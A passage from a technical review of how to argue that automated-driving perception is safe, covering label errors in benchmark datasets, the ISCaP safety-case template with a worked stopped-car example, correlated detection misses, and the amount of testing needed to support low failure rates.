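Another approach uses people as the reference instead of a definition. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2022) require that the network's judgement stay the same when a change to an image does not affect human judgement.

Hu and colleagues score the change to an image from 0 to 1, based on an existing measure of how degraded it would look to a person. About 2,000 participants saw ordinary photographs and ones degraded by effects such as blur, frost and noise, each for a fifth of a second, and decided whether they contained a car. For each effect, Hu and colleagues looked for the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly. It was 0.84 for frost, 0.98 for blur and only 0.48 for shifts in colour. The requirement for frost is that the network be at least as accurate on images with a change of up to 0.84 as on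 the originals. A second version compares the network's answers before and after the change, so it needs no labels.

This gives engineers an empirical basis for deciding how much frost a detector should tolerate, which they would otherwise have to guess. But the requirement only compares accuracy before and after a change to the image. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network passes despite getting only one image in three right both before and after a change in brightness. The statistical check, however, is too strict. It demands 95% confidence that accuracy has not fallen at all, so a network whose accuracy was unchanged would pass only about one time in twenty. Allowing a small, stated drop in accuracy would fix this.

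The limits also apply only to the kind of images used to set them. For frost, the limit fell from 0.84 to 0.61 on a dataset of much smaller images. Setting limits for pedestrian detection would require repeating the experiment with pedestrians in road scenes, preferably using video, because drivers watch the road continuously and the experiment showed each image for only a fifth of a second.

Human sight is not always the right standard either. In the video from the Tempe car, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, although investigators who visited the site at night found that a person there could see considerably more than the video shows. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. A requirement based on what people can see in that video would have set a lower standard than the car's sensors could already meet.

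### Properties that every pedestrian has

Engineers who cannot state all of T may still be able to state part of it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* gives the example of a rule that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, which a program can use to reject false detections. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) develops this idea of a partial specification, which can contain necessary conditions (such as the height limit), sufficient conditions, and invariants (changes to the input that don't change the right answer). For example, adding snow to a picture of a pedestrian gives another picture of a pedestrian. Engineers can use these rules to generate new training and test images, or put a hand-written program in front of the network to decide the cases that the rules settle.

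An engineer can check a rule of this kind exactly, but necessary conditions constrain only what the detector reports. A detector that never reports anybody satisfies the rule that every reported pedestrian is under 9 feet tall, yet missing a pedestrian can be fatal. Invariants do constrain misses, but they need limits, because enough snow will hide anyone. Experiments like those of Hu and colleagues could supply the limits, and the two proposals would probably be more useful together than either is alone. Even together, they would require only that the detector treat the snowy picture like the clear one, and someone would still have to specify what the clear one contains.

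### When the ground truth is wrong

That person is usually an annotator, who can make mistakes, so a test compares a detector with evidence about T rather than with T itself.

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four widely used datasets and had experts search samples of the images for objects without a label. In Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the original labels lacked 11.1% of the visible objects. In KITTI they lacked 41.5%, but this includes regions that its makers had marked as "don't care". The new labels still lacked 3.8% of the visible objects in Cityscapes and 11.6% in KITTI. Objects labelled with the wrong class were rarer than objects with no label.

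Most of the missing objects are small, hidden or crowded together, and a car may not need to know about all of them. If we count only objects that are at least 40 pixels high and whose class at least 80% of annotators agree on, the omissions fall to 3.6% of the number of original labels in Cityscapes and 2.4% in KITTI. For KITTI's pedestrians, the 2025 study put the share of missing or badly placed labels at between 18% and 49%, depending on which objects count. About half of the errors in the 18% figure were badly placed boxes.

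Now suppose a safety case contains the claim that a detector has a recall of 99.9%, which allows one miss per thousand pedestrians. If the labels omit a share u of the pedestrians and the detector finds a share r of the labelled ones, its true recall lies somewhere between

(1 − u)r and (1 − u)r + u,

because the test gives no information about the people without labels. With r = 99.9% and u = 2.4%, the true figure could be anything from 97.5% to 99.9%. It is probably nearer the bottom of that range, since a person whom annotators overlooked is likely to be hard for a detector too.

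Even much better labels are not accurate enough for the 99.9% test. Penquitt and colleagues estimated from a sample that their corrected KITTI labels still omitted about 0.5% of pedestrians, which would put the lower limit at 99.4%. About 0.8% of the boxes were duplicates. If each detection can match only one box, the duplicates would count as misses, and a perfect detector would score about 99.2%. It would therefore fail the test, and the engineers would have to examine every apparent miss by hand.

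That is feasible for apparent misses, because there are few of them. People whom both the annotators and the detector overlooked are much harder to find. Software that looks for label errors failed to find up to 66% of them in the 2025 study, mostly because it relies on detectors to propose where the missing people are. The most thorough labelling took nearly four minutes of annotators' time per box.

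Engineers can adjust a test result for label errors if they know how common the errors are, but measuring that requires a reference more accurate than the labels. Staged scenes could provide one, because the actors' positions are recorded even when an annotator can't see them. To support a claim of 99.9% detection, a study using staged scenes would have to show that the labels omit well under one in a thousand of the pedestrians who affect how the car should drive.

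Annotators can disagree without any of them making a mistake, so more careful labelling will not remove some disagreements. Engineers can make the claim testable by restricting it to people whom, say, 80% of annotators recognise. But the claim then excludes people whom fewer annotators recognise, such as someone half hidden behind a van who may be about to step into the road.

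## From crash rates to errors in single frames

Even if annotators labelled every image perfectly, recall would not show how dangerous a detector's errors are. Suppose two detectors are each tested in a driverless car that approaches 1,000 stopped cars, and each processes 100 images of every stopped car. The first detector misses each car in five scattered images. The second detects 950 of the cars in every image but never detects the other 50. Both have a recall of 95%. The first detector's errors are probably harmless, because driverless cars use a tracker, a program that follows objects from image to image and bridges short gaps. With the second detector, the driverless car may hit the 50 cars that are never detected.

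Mean average precision averages over cut-offs and classes, so it includes cut-offs the car never uses, and better detection of lorries can make up for worse detection of cyclists. The usual measures of position error also ignore the direction of the error. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows two boxes for the same lorry that get identical scores, although one places the lorry too far away and could make the car brake too late.

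The length of a gap in detection can matter more than the share of frames (single images or lidar scans) with a detection. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the perception part of Apollo, an open-source driving system, with a program that reported the true positions of other road users but temporarily left some out. In simulations where the car followed another vehicle to a red light, collisions became rarer as the share of time with a detection rose to about 75%, and further increases made no difference. The length of the longest gap had a much stronger effect.

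The result was different for a pedestrian crossing the road. The program detected the pedestrian in every frame, but the tracker sometimes treated the detection as a new object. As the chance of this error approached one half, the car could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake, much as in Tempe. Frequent brief interruptions were therefore tolerable when following a car but dangerous when a pedestrian was crossing, so no single rule about errors fits both situations.

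### The Integration Safety Case for Perception

Salay and colleagues therefore start from the situation. Their Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) is a template for the part of a safety case that connects a claim about crashes to test results for the perception component. Its top claim is that, in a randomly chosen frame of driving, the probability of a crash caused by misperception is below some bound. They assume that everything else, including the brakes and the planning software, works as designed.

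The central concept is the *hazardous misperception pattern*, which combines a situation in which some wrong action by the car would cause a crash with the set of all sequences of misperceptions that would lead to that action. For example, suppose the car is waiting to turn left while another car approaches. Turning would cause a crash, and the car might turn if its detector missed the approaching car for long enough or placed it too far away. The same misses would do no harm if the approaching car were still 300 metres off.

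If S is the situation and M means that one of these sequences occurs in it, the probability of a crash from this pattern is a product of three factors:

P(crash, M, S) = P(crash | M, S) × P(M | S) × P(S)

The first factor is the crash rate, which engineers can estimate by injecting misperceptions into a simulation. The second is the misperception rate. The third is exposure, or how often the situation occurs, which should already be known from the hazard analysis of the whole car. Only the misperception rate depends much on the choice of detector. The argument also requires that misperception cannot cause a crash in S without M, since the product would otherwise leave some crashes out.

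Salay and colleagues define the patterns so that they do not overlap, which makes it possible to add up their bounds. They then add a residual for crashes that fit no pattern on the list. The total is in effect a risk budget, which engineers can divide among situations such as left turns and stopped cars.

Misperceptions are much more common in some conditions than in others, such as rain, glare or a crowded street. ISCaP splits the misperception rate accordingly:

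P(M | S) = Σⱼ P(M | S, Cⱼ) × P(Cⱼ | S)

The conditions Cⱼ must not overlap, and one of them, the nominal condition, covers everything the others leave out. Weather offices can supply some of their probabilities, and vehicle sales figures can show how common cars of each colour are. Engineers must check that these probabilities apply to the situation in question, because rain, for example, is more likely than usual when the road is slippery.

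The last step goes from sequences to single frames, because a detector test normally produces a score per frame. For each ground truth y, let H(y) be the set of outputs that count as hazardous. The frame metric is then

m = (test frames whose output is in H(y)) / (all test frames)

The formula printed in the paper counts the outputs *outside* H(y). This must be a slip, because Salay and colleagues describe and use m as a measure of hazardous misperceptions. Unlike recall, m can cover only the object that matters, such as the nearest car ahead. Salay and colleagues then use a formula they call the linking expression to bound the probability of a hazardous sequence in terms of m. The linking expression can differ between conditions, because errors caused by rain may be independent from frame to frame, while errors caused by a shiny car will probably last as long as the car is in view.

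### A stopped car ahead

Salay and colleagues work through one pattern in full. The detector is PointPillars, a network that finds objects in lidar data, and the test data come from KITTI, so the operating domain is a small German city on clear summer days. The car drives at up to 40 km/h and processes ten frames a second.

At that speed it starts to brake about 35 metres before a stopped car, brakes gently at 2.01 metres per second squared, and comes to rest 4 metres short of it after 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. The danger is that the detector loses the stopped car on the way, and the moving car speeds up instead of braking. Suppose this happens 19.65 metres from the stopped car, at about 7.9 metres per second. After 0.48 seconds of full acceleration, the moving car reaches 9.4 metres per second with 15.5 metres left, just enough to stop with emergency braking at 2.86 metres per second squared.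 If the detector lost the stopped car for any longer, the cars would collide.

At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is five frames. The tracker keeps an object in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a collision requires at least 9 + 5 = 14 misses. Salay and colleagues count any 14 misses among the 55 frames as hazardous, whether or not they are consecutive.

The limit of 14 misses depends on the car as much as on the detector. If the brakes can slow the car at 6 metres per second squared, as in the motorway example, the same calculation gives a tolerable interruption of about 0.84 seconds and a limit of 18 misses. In this sense, the limit is already a simple contract between perception and control.

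If each frame has the same miss probability p and misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

P(M | S) ≤ Σ C(55, l) × pˡ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ, summed from l = 14 to 55

Salay and colleagues separate crowded scenes, which have more than ten objects within 40 metres, from all others. To allow for sampling error in the measured miss rate, they set p to the upper end of its approximate 99% confidence interval.

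| | Nominal | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper limit on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper limit on the share of such scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Product of the last two rows | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two products add up to about 10⁻⁴, which bounds the misperception rate. For the exposure, Salay and colleagues assume a stopped car every 500 metres. The moving car travels 1.11 metres per frame, so one frame in 450, or 0.0022, ends an approach to a stopped car. They set the crash rate to 1. The final bound is 1 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.0022 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame.

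The paper does not convert this per-frame bound into crashes per hour, which would be easier to judge. An hour has 36,000 frames, so the bound is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or one in roughly 125 hours. At that rate, a full-time driver would hit a stopped car every few weeks, which no one would accept.

But the bound is an upper limit, and several assumptions raise it. It treats any set of 14 misses as a crash, although two separate runs of nine would do no harm because the tracker would cover most of each. It also assumes that every junction has a stopped car and every approach takes 55 frames, although many approaches start below the speed limit and take fewer. The margins for sampling error raise the bound most. With the measured rates and no margins, it would be about 170 times lower, because the tail probability depends on roughly the fourteenth power of p. A small error in the frame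 metric therefore causes a large error in the claim about crashes. For example, raising p in nominal scenes from 0.052 to 0.067 multiplies the tail probability by about 19.

### Misses that come in runs

All the steps down to single frames are deductive, as Rushby's rule requires, but the last one holds only with the side claim that misses are independent across frames. Salay and colleagues admit that this claim fails for unusual cars, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably miss it in every later frame too. They did not calculate the effect. The following figures are recalculated from their numbers for nominal scenes, all with the same miss rate of 0.067.

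| Assumption about the misses | Probability of 14 or more in 55 frames |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.0000115 |
| In runs that last half a second on average | about 0.06 |
| All 55 frames or none | 0.067 |
| Worst case for any kind of dependence | 0.26 |

The second row uses the same model as Piazzoni and colleagues, a two-state Markov chain in which the chance of a miss depends only on whether the detector missed the previous frame. The last row follows from the average number of misses per approach. At a miss rate of 0.067 that average is 3.7, so at most 3.7/14 of all approaches can have 14 or more misses. If, in both crowded and nominal scenes, the detector misses either every frame of an approach or none, the bound for the whole example rises from 0.008 to between five and six crashes per hour.

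Full dependence is unrealistic, but a small amount is enough to invalidate the argument. Suppose that one stopped car in a thousand is of a kind that PointPillars never detects. In a test on 1,479 frames, this would add one or two misses to the 77 that occurred anyway, too few to notice. Yet the probability of a hazardous sequence would be at least 0.001, ten times the bound that Salay and colleagues derived.

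Published data suggest that misses come in runs. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which BEVFusion, a detector that combines lidar and cameras, missed a vehicle directly ahead for about 16 seconds, or some 160 frames in a row at ten frames a second. The detector missed 44% of cars in that dataset, and if its misses were independent, such a run would have a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁷. In another dataset it missed a vehicle in the car's lane for 38 frames, or 19 seconds. Kaul and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how common such runs are. In some of the misses, the detector may have reported the vehicle in the wrong place, because a box more than 2 metres off counted as a miss.

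*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) provides weaker evidence of a different sort. It studied CenterPoint, a lidar detector. In 15% of frames, CenterPoint missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. Yatbaz and colleagues trained a second network to recognise these frames from CenterPoint's internal signals. The second network was not good at ranking frames by the risk of a miss, but it did almost as well for misses 1.5 seconds later as for misses in the current frame. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because some errors persist.

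Dependence between frames can also make a detector seem worse than it is. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a situation where an error would cause a collision. They estimated that probability at about 0.2 for missed vehicles, using drone recordings of German motorways. The detector, PointPillars, had three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total in 1.4 hours of lidar data from another source. Oboril and colleagues counted every frame as a new error, which gives 12.1 errors per hour (the paper prints "per second") and a collision every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss once would have given a collision every 2.3 hours.

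They acknowledge this limitation and plan to add the duration of errors to the model. Their multiplication also assumes that errors and dangerous situations are independent, but heavy rain, for example, could make both more likely. ISCaP avoids this assumption because its misperception rate applies only within the situation.

Treating every miss as a crash is a simple way to avoid the question of dependence. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) did this in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, where they applied ISCaP's stopped-car pattern to YOLOv5, a camera detector, using a large set of American road images. A program grouped the images by weather, scene, time of day and image quality, and they excluded two of the ten groups from the operating domain because the detector was unreliable there. For the rest, they bounded the miss rate at 0.23 per frame and the crash rate at 5.1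 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, or about 18 crashes per hour. Full dependence would give the same figure, since one miss would then mean a miss in every frame. The bound avoids objections about dependence, but it is too high to support any useful claim.

Engineers could measure sequences directly by recording many approaches to stopped vehicles and counting those with 14 or more misses. Estimating a probability near 10⁻⁴ would require tens of thousands of approaches, while Salay and colleagues had 1,546 frames from KITTI. With a smaller study, engineers could at least replace the assumption of independence with a model fitted to how long misses last for different kinds of vehicle and in different weather. They would have to repeat some of this after retraining, since a new version of a network might miss fewer frames but miss them in longer runs. Salay and colleagues expect a new version to affect only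 the claims about per-frame error rates, which is too optimistic if the linking expression also depends on the network.

### Three misses in 67 frames

The crowded scenes account for 89% of the final bound because their sample is small, even though PointPillars missed the car ahead slightly less often in them than in nominal scenes. The measured miss rate of 0.045 comes from three misses in 67 frames, and the margin for sampling error is larger than that rate.

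Even this margin is too small. Salay and colleagues approximate the binomial distribution by a normal one, which they consider acceptable for more than 30 samples, but the approximation is poor when the expected number of misses is about three. An exact 99% interval for 3 misses in 67 frames extends to 0.154 instead of 0.110, which raises the probability of 14 or more misses from 0.002 to about 0.037. With no other change, the bound for the whole example becomes about 0.13 crashes per hour, or one every eight hours, 16 times the original figure.

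Salay and colleagues suggest using ISCaP to find the conditions that contribute most to the risk. In the example, the template instead identifies the condition with the least data. That is still useful, because adding test frames from crowded streets would be the most efficient way to lower the bound. But engineers who took the result to mean that crowds contribute most to the risk might spend time improving a detector that has no particular problem with crowds.

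### Metrics weighted by danger

Other researchers have looked for a single score that reflects danger better than recall does. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) considers an object's speed, direction, distance and size, and the damage a collision would do. *EPSM* (2025) adds lane-detection errors and how they interact with object-detection errors. On a dataset of simulated accidents, the combined score revealed dangerous errors that precision and recall did not.

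Kaul and colleagues express the danger in physical units. For a missed object they calculate how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it. If the object is stationary at distance R, and the car has speed v and reaction time t, the answer is

a = v² / (2(R − vt))

A car travelling at 40 km/h with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 3.7 metres per second squared to stop before an object 20 metres away, but at only 1.3 for one 50 metres away. A phantom object is measured by the total speed the car would lose while the phantom persists. Across two large datasets and three detection systems, between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the thresholds chosen for critical errors.

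Not all errors above the thresholds are dangerous either. Kaul and colleagues ignored lanes and judged whether a collision was possible only by how fast vehicles can accelerate and turn. In one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars that scored as critical were outside the path of the car that missed them. They recommend using the scores to find cases worth examining, and explicitly not for certification.

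Liao and colleagues have gone furthest in checking a score against crashes. Their measure is high if a predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. It does not penalize a box for being too large or too near. They average this measure with the nuScenes Detection Score, a common benchmark that also accounts for missed objects and false detections. In their earlier simulations, the correlation with the collision rate was 0.70 for mean average precision, 0.81 for the nuScenes score alone and 0.93 for the combination.

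They also trained a complete driving network to give more weight to the near side of objects. Its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. Its score on the standard nuScenes metric also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a team choosing between the two versions by that score would have picked the one with more collisions.

A high correlation helps engineers choose between detectors, but a safety case needs a rate. Liao and colleagues show how difficult this step is when they estimate the benefit of roadside sensors at a junction with 5.48 collisions a year. They assume a linear relation between a detection score and collisions, with a slope of

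correlation × (standard deviation of collisions) / (standard deviation of the score)

Liao and colleagues set the standard deviation of collisions to √5.48, which is how much the yearly count at one junction would vary by chance. The slope requires the variation in collisions between better and worse detectors, which √5.48 doesn't measure. Their estimate of 2.67 collisions a year therefore has little basis, and they say themselves that it rests on strong assumptions.

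ISCaP produces a rate because each of its metrics applies to one situation and has a specified role in a calculation. But engineers need a separate metric, test set and linking expression for every pattern and condition.

### Patterns missing from the list

Salay and colleagues leave the residual in their example unknown because they treat only one pattern, and a real safety case would need many more. The stopped-car pattern itself covers only missed detections, but the automated car might also stop braking because it placed the obstacle in the next lane or classified it as moving. In Tempe, the hazardous sequence was a series of changes in classification. False alarms need their own patterns. Oboril and colleagues calculated that at 130 km/h a false alarm would produce a severe rear-end collision only if it caused hard braking for about a second and the vehicle behind was less than 20 metres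 away.

Salay and colleagues suggest bounding the residual by starting from a catalogue of pre-crash situations compiled for NHTSA, the American road safety authority. The catalogue covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, so the remaining 0.6% could be a basis for the residual. But this is a share of crashes, not a probability per frame, so engineers would still have to multiply it by a crash rate. The catalogue also describes crashes by human drivers, so the crashes most likely to be missing are those caused by errors only a machine would make, such as failing to detect a lorry straight ahead for 16 seconds.

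Within a known situation, engineers can test the list by simulation. They generate many random drives, inject errors, and check whether every crash contains one of the listed sequences. This can reveal missing sequences of errors but not missing situations, because the simulation contains only the situations somebody thought of. The best evidence about missing situations would come from cars in service. If operators checked every crash and near-crash caused by perception against the list, the rate of events that fit no listed sequence would be a direct estimate of how often the list fails. Nobody has published such a record for any fleet in a form that would let an assessor estimate this rate.

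## How much testing supports a failure rate

Each factor in Salay and colleagues' product is a probability that engineers have to estimate from a limited number of trials. In the motorway example, the detector must miss no more than eight stopped vehicles in a million encounters. Supporting that figure takes a great many test encounters, even if they resemble those on the road, which is a separate problem.

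Engineers state reliability as a probability of failure per demand or per hour. A demand is an occasion on which the component has to do its job, such as an encounter with a stopped vehicle. Accuracy on a test set is the share of images in one particular collection that the network gets right. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of daytime images and 5% of night images. It fails on 3% of images in a test set with equal numbers of both, but on 1.4% in a car that does a tenth of its driving at night.

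The allowed failure rate per demand depends heavily on what counts as a demand. If a detector processes ten frames a second and every bad frame counts as a failure, a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour allows 2.8 × 10⁻¹² failures per frame. If the car meets a stopped vehicle once in 100 hours and only a missed vehicle counts as a failure, the same limit allows one failure in 100,000 encounters.

### Three divided by the failure rate

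Suppose each demand fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For confidence c in the claim that the failure probability is below p, this chance must be at most 1 − c, which gives

n ≥ ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so 95% confidence requires about 3/p demands without a failure. 95% confidence means that a component with a failure probability of p or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the component's failure probability is below p.

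The motorway detector would have to report about 375,000 stopped vehicles in a row. If a company claims that its cars average 3.85 million km between collisions, it needs about 11.5 million km without one, which 100 cars could cover in about a year. A claim of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour requires 30 million hours without a failure. That is 3,400 years for one car, or more than three years for 1,000 cars driving day and night.

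One failure during the test raises the number of demands needed from 3/p to 4.7/p, where p is the claimed failure rate, and a second raises it to 6.3/p. A component that meets the claim can also fail the test by chance. If its true failure rate is a third of p, it has only a 37% chance of completing 3/p demands without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its true failure rate must be about a thirtieth of p.

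Two papers from 1993 established these limits for software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that it is often impossible to demonstrate that a system meets such requirements, even when it might meet them.

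Butler and Finelli also tried extrapolating from bug fixes. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years. Extrapolating across retrained versions of a network is even less reliable, because a new version may be worse than the last and the earlier trend would not reveal it.

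Their calculations allow one exception, because rare demands can be tested faster than they occur. If a test takes a tenth of a second and the demand arises once a day, the expected testing time before the first failure falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight-control software runs ten or more cycles a second. A detector runs as often, but stopped vehicles are rare, and engineers can replay recorded encounters with them at high speed. The remaining difficulty is recording hundreds of thousands of different encounters.

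### A hundred frames from one clip

Counting frames instead of encounters seems to solve this, since 10,000 clips of 100 frames each make a million trials. But frames from one clip show the same vehicle in the same light, and the formula assumes independent trials. If failures in any two frames of a clip have correlation ρ, and each clip has m frames, the variance of the measured failure rate is larger than for independent frames by the factor

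1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 frames per clip and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 50.5, so the million frames are equivalent to about 19,800 independent ones, or two per clip. If the detector made no errors on the million frames, the test would support a failure rate of roughly 150 per million instead of 3 per million.

This is only a rule of thumb for a test without failures. For continuous recordings, it is more direct to work out how long the test must be to catch a run of failures. If runs last L frames on average, this takes about 3L/p frames. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes such dependence by the probability Λ that an execution fails when the previous one failed. The average run then lasts 1/(1 − Λ) frames, so a Λ of 0.8 makes the test five times as long, and a Λ of 0.99 makes it a hundred times as long. A test without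 failures provides no data on Λ. Engineers would have to take it from earlier versions or other detectors, and nobody has shown that Λ carries over from one network to another.

Another remedy is to count each object once. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) defines an input as the frame in which an object first comes into view. This removes the dependence between frames in a clip, but two vehicles seen in the same fog are still not independent trials.

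### Starting from a prior belief

An assessor who already has reason to trust a system should need less testing. Bayesian inference can account for this, but it requires a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test. Few assessors could justify a complete one. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask for only two things: a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε, and a lower bound on the rate. They then find the prior that fits both and gives the least confidence in the claim. This is conservative Bayesian inference, which Bloomfield and colleagues suggested for combining development and trial evidence.

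After n miles without a failure, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on ε and the rest just above the claimed rate p. The resulting confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the claim that driverless cars are as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. They set ε a hundred times lower and θ to 0.9. The odds in favour of the claim start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Each mile without a fatality multiplies the odds by about 1 + (p − ε), so the test needs

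n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 0.747 / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

The figures of 69, 275 and 476 million in the table come from Zhao and colleagues, and the rest come from applying the same formulas to other cases.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles needed without a fatality | Total miles needed with one fatality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 69 million | 1,560 million |
| 0.5 | 273 million | 1,760 million |
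| 0.1 | 476 million | 1,960 million |
| None (the 3/p rule) | 275 million | 435 million |

How much testing the method saves depends on the prior belief. At θ = 0.9, the assessor is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the claim requires, and the 69 million miles only raise confidence in the claim from 90% to 95%. If θ is below about one half, the method requires more testing than the 3/p rule. It also never supports a claim stronger than ε, however long the test.

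The last column shows the effect of a single fatality. The least favourable prior now assumes that a car that meets the goal is at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A fatality is almost impossible for such a car, so one fatality is strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. The floor is a rough judgement, yet raising it to 10⁻¹² would cut the 1,560 million miles to about 920 million.

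Zhao and colleagues suggest that a high θ could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Such a subsystem may justify a prior for the whole car, but not for the network.

Retraining also weakens the result, but Zhao and colleagues allow some credit for tests of an older version if the assessor can state a probability that the new one is at least as safe. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If that probability is 0.99, the new version needs 19 million miles of its own, and if it is 0.8, the new version needs 170 million. A version assessed from scratch needs only 69 million, less than the 170 million, because that assessment starts with 90% confidence in the new version itself.

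### When the type of failure matters

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) apply the method to a component, a monitor that either allows the car's planned movement or intervenes. The monitor can therefore fail by a false alarm or by a miss. They ask what happens if the log records that a failure occurred but not which type it was.

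The type of failure makes no difference until one occurs. After one failure, an assessor who knows only the total number of failures can regain 95% confidence with further testing, but one who knows that the failure was a miss may never regain it. This is because the prior sets a minimum for the total failure probability but not for the probability of each type. The prior therefore allows for every good monitor failing only by false alarms, in which case a single miss would rule them all out.

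If the assessor can also justify a floor for each failure type, confidence can recover after a failure, but slowly. In an example from Salako and Muhammad, with an extremely strict target chosen for illustration, the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct classifications. An assessor who ignores the failure's type then needs about 10¹⁰ more classifications without a failure, while one who considers it needs about 10¹³. At ten classifications a second, these would take about 30 years and 30,000 years. If the type of a failure in an ordinary log is unknown, the assessor should calculate the confidence for every possible type and use the lowest.

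The type can be hard to record. When a monitor triggers the brakes and no accident follows, somebody has to work out what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation that may be wrong.

Salako and Muhammad also examine doubt about independence by letting the assessor assign some probability to each outcome depending on the previous one. For a claim of at most one failure in 100 classifications, confidence in the claim first rises as correct classifications accumulate, then falls towards zero. A poor monitor would also produce a very long run without failures during a long stretch of easy driving. More miles of the same kind therefore stop helping at some point, and the assessor needs evidence that conditions varied.

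### Dividing the inputs into cells

Dong and colleagues try to get more out of each labelled image. They divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same right answer. This relies on an observation about common image collections, in which images of different classes always differ by at least some minimum distance. For each cell i they estimate the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls in it, and they feed the network random inputs from the cell to estimate its error rate λᵢ there. The probability of misclassifying the next input is then

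λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ × λᵢ

One labelled image thus provides many test cases, and errors count in proportion to how often the inputs occur.

In their simplest example, the inputs are points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The estimate of λ is 0.0049, or 0.49%, although the network got 1.8% of the test points wrong. If the test points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes its data do, then 1.8% is also a fair estimate of λ, and it is nearly four times as high.

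The treatment of empty cells may explain part of the gap. When a cell contains no labelled point, Dong and colleagues take the network's own majority answer as the ground truth, so an empty cell in which the network is always wrong counts as one in which it is always right. Regions where the network performs very badly are the main concern for a safety case, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs something better there.

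The published upper limit on λ, 0.004899, also looks too close to the estimate. The formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, and the variance given is 0.000004, so the limit should be about 0.0088. Either the 0.000004 is actually a standard deviation or the calculation left out the square root.

The method is much harder to apply to images. Dong and colleagues tested it on a simulated underwater inspection vehicle that has to recognise six objects, including a pipe and an oil barrel. Each 256-by-256-pixel colour image consists of 196,608 numbers, so the number of cells would have more than 100,000 digits. They therefore used a second network to compress each image to eight numbers, estimated the operational profile from those, and tested only a random sample of small neighbourhoods around known images.

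The detector, YOLOv3, had a mean average precision of 0.92 on the test images. A second version, which Dong and colleagues trained on deliberately disturbed images, scored 0.85, and its average precision for the docking cage was 0.71, down from 0.91. Yet the second version was more reliable by the cell method's estimate. In their results for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the estimated failure probability also fell, from 0.32 to 0.10, while the test error rose from 8.5% to 16.3%.

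These rankings are right only if the disturbances in real use resemble the random ones in the test, which Dong and colleagues assume to be uniform within each cell. For a medical decision tool with 11 inputs, the method's results agreed with those from 100,000 plain random samples. For camera images, a comparison of the predicted failure probability with a count of failures in operation is still missing.

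### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are more common than collisions. Extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels, offers a way to infer the rate of one from the other. For many kinds of data, the amount z by which a value exceeds a high threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

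P(excess > z) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

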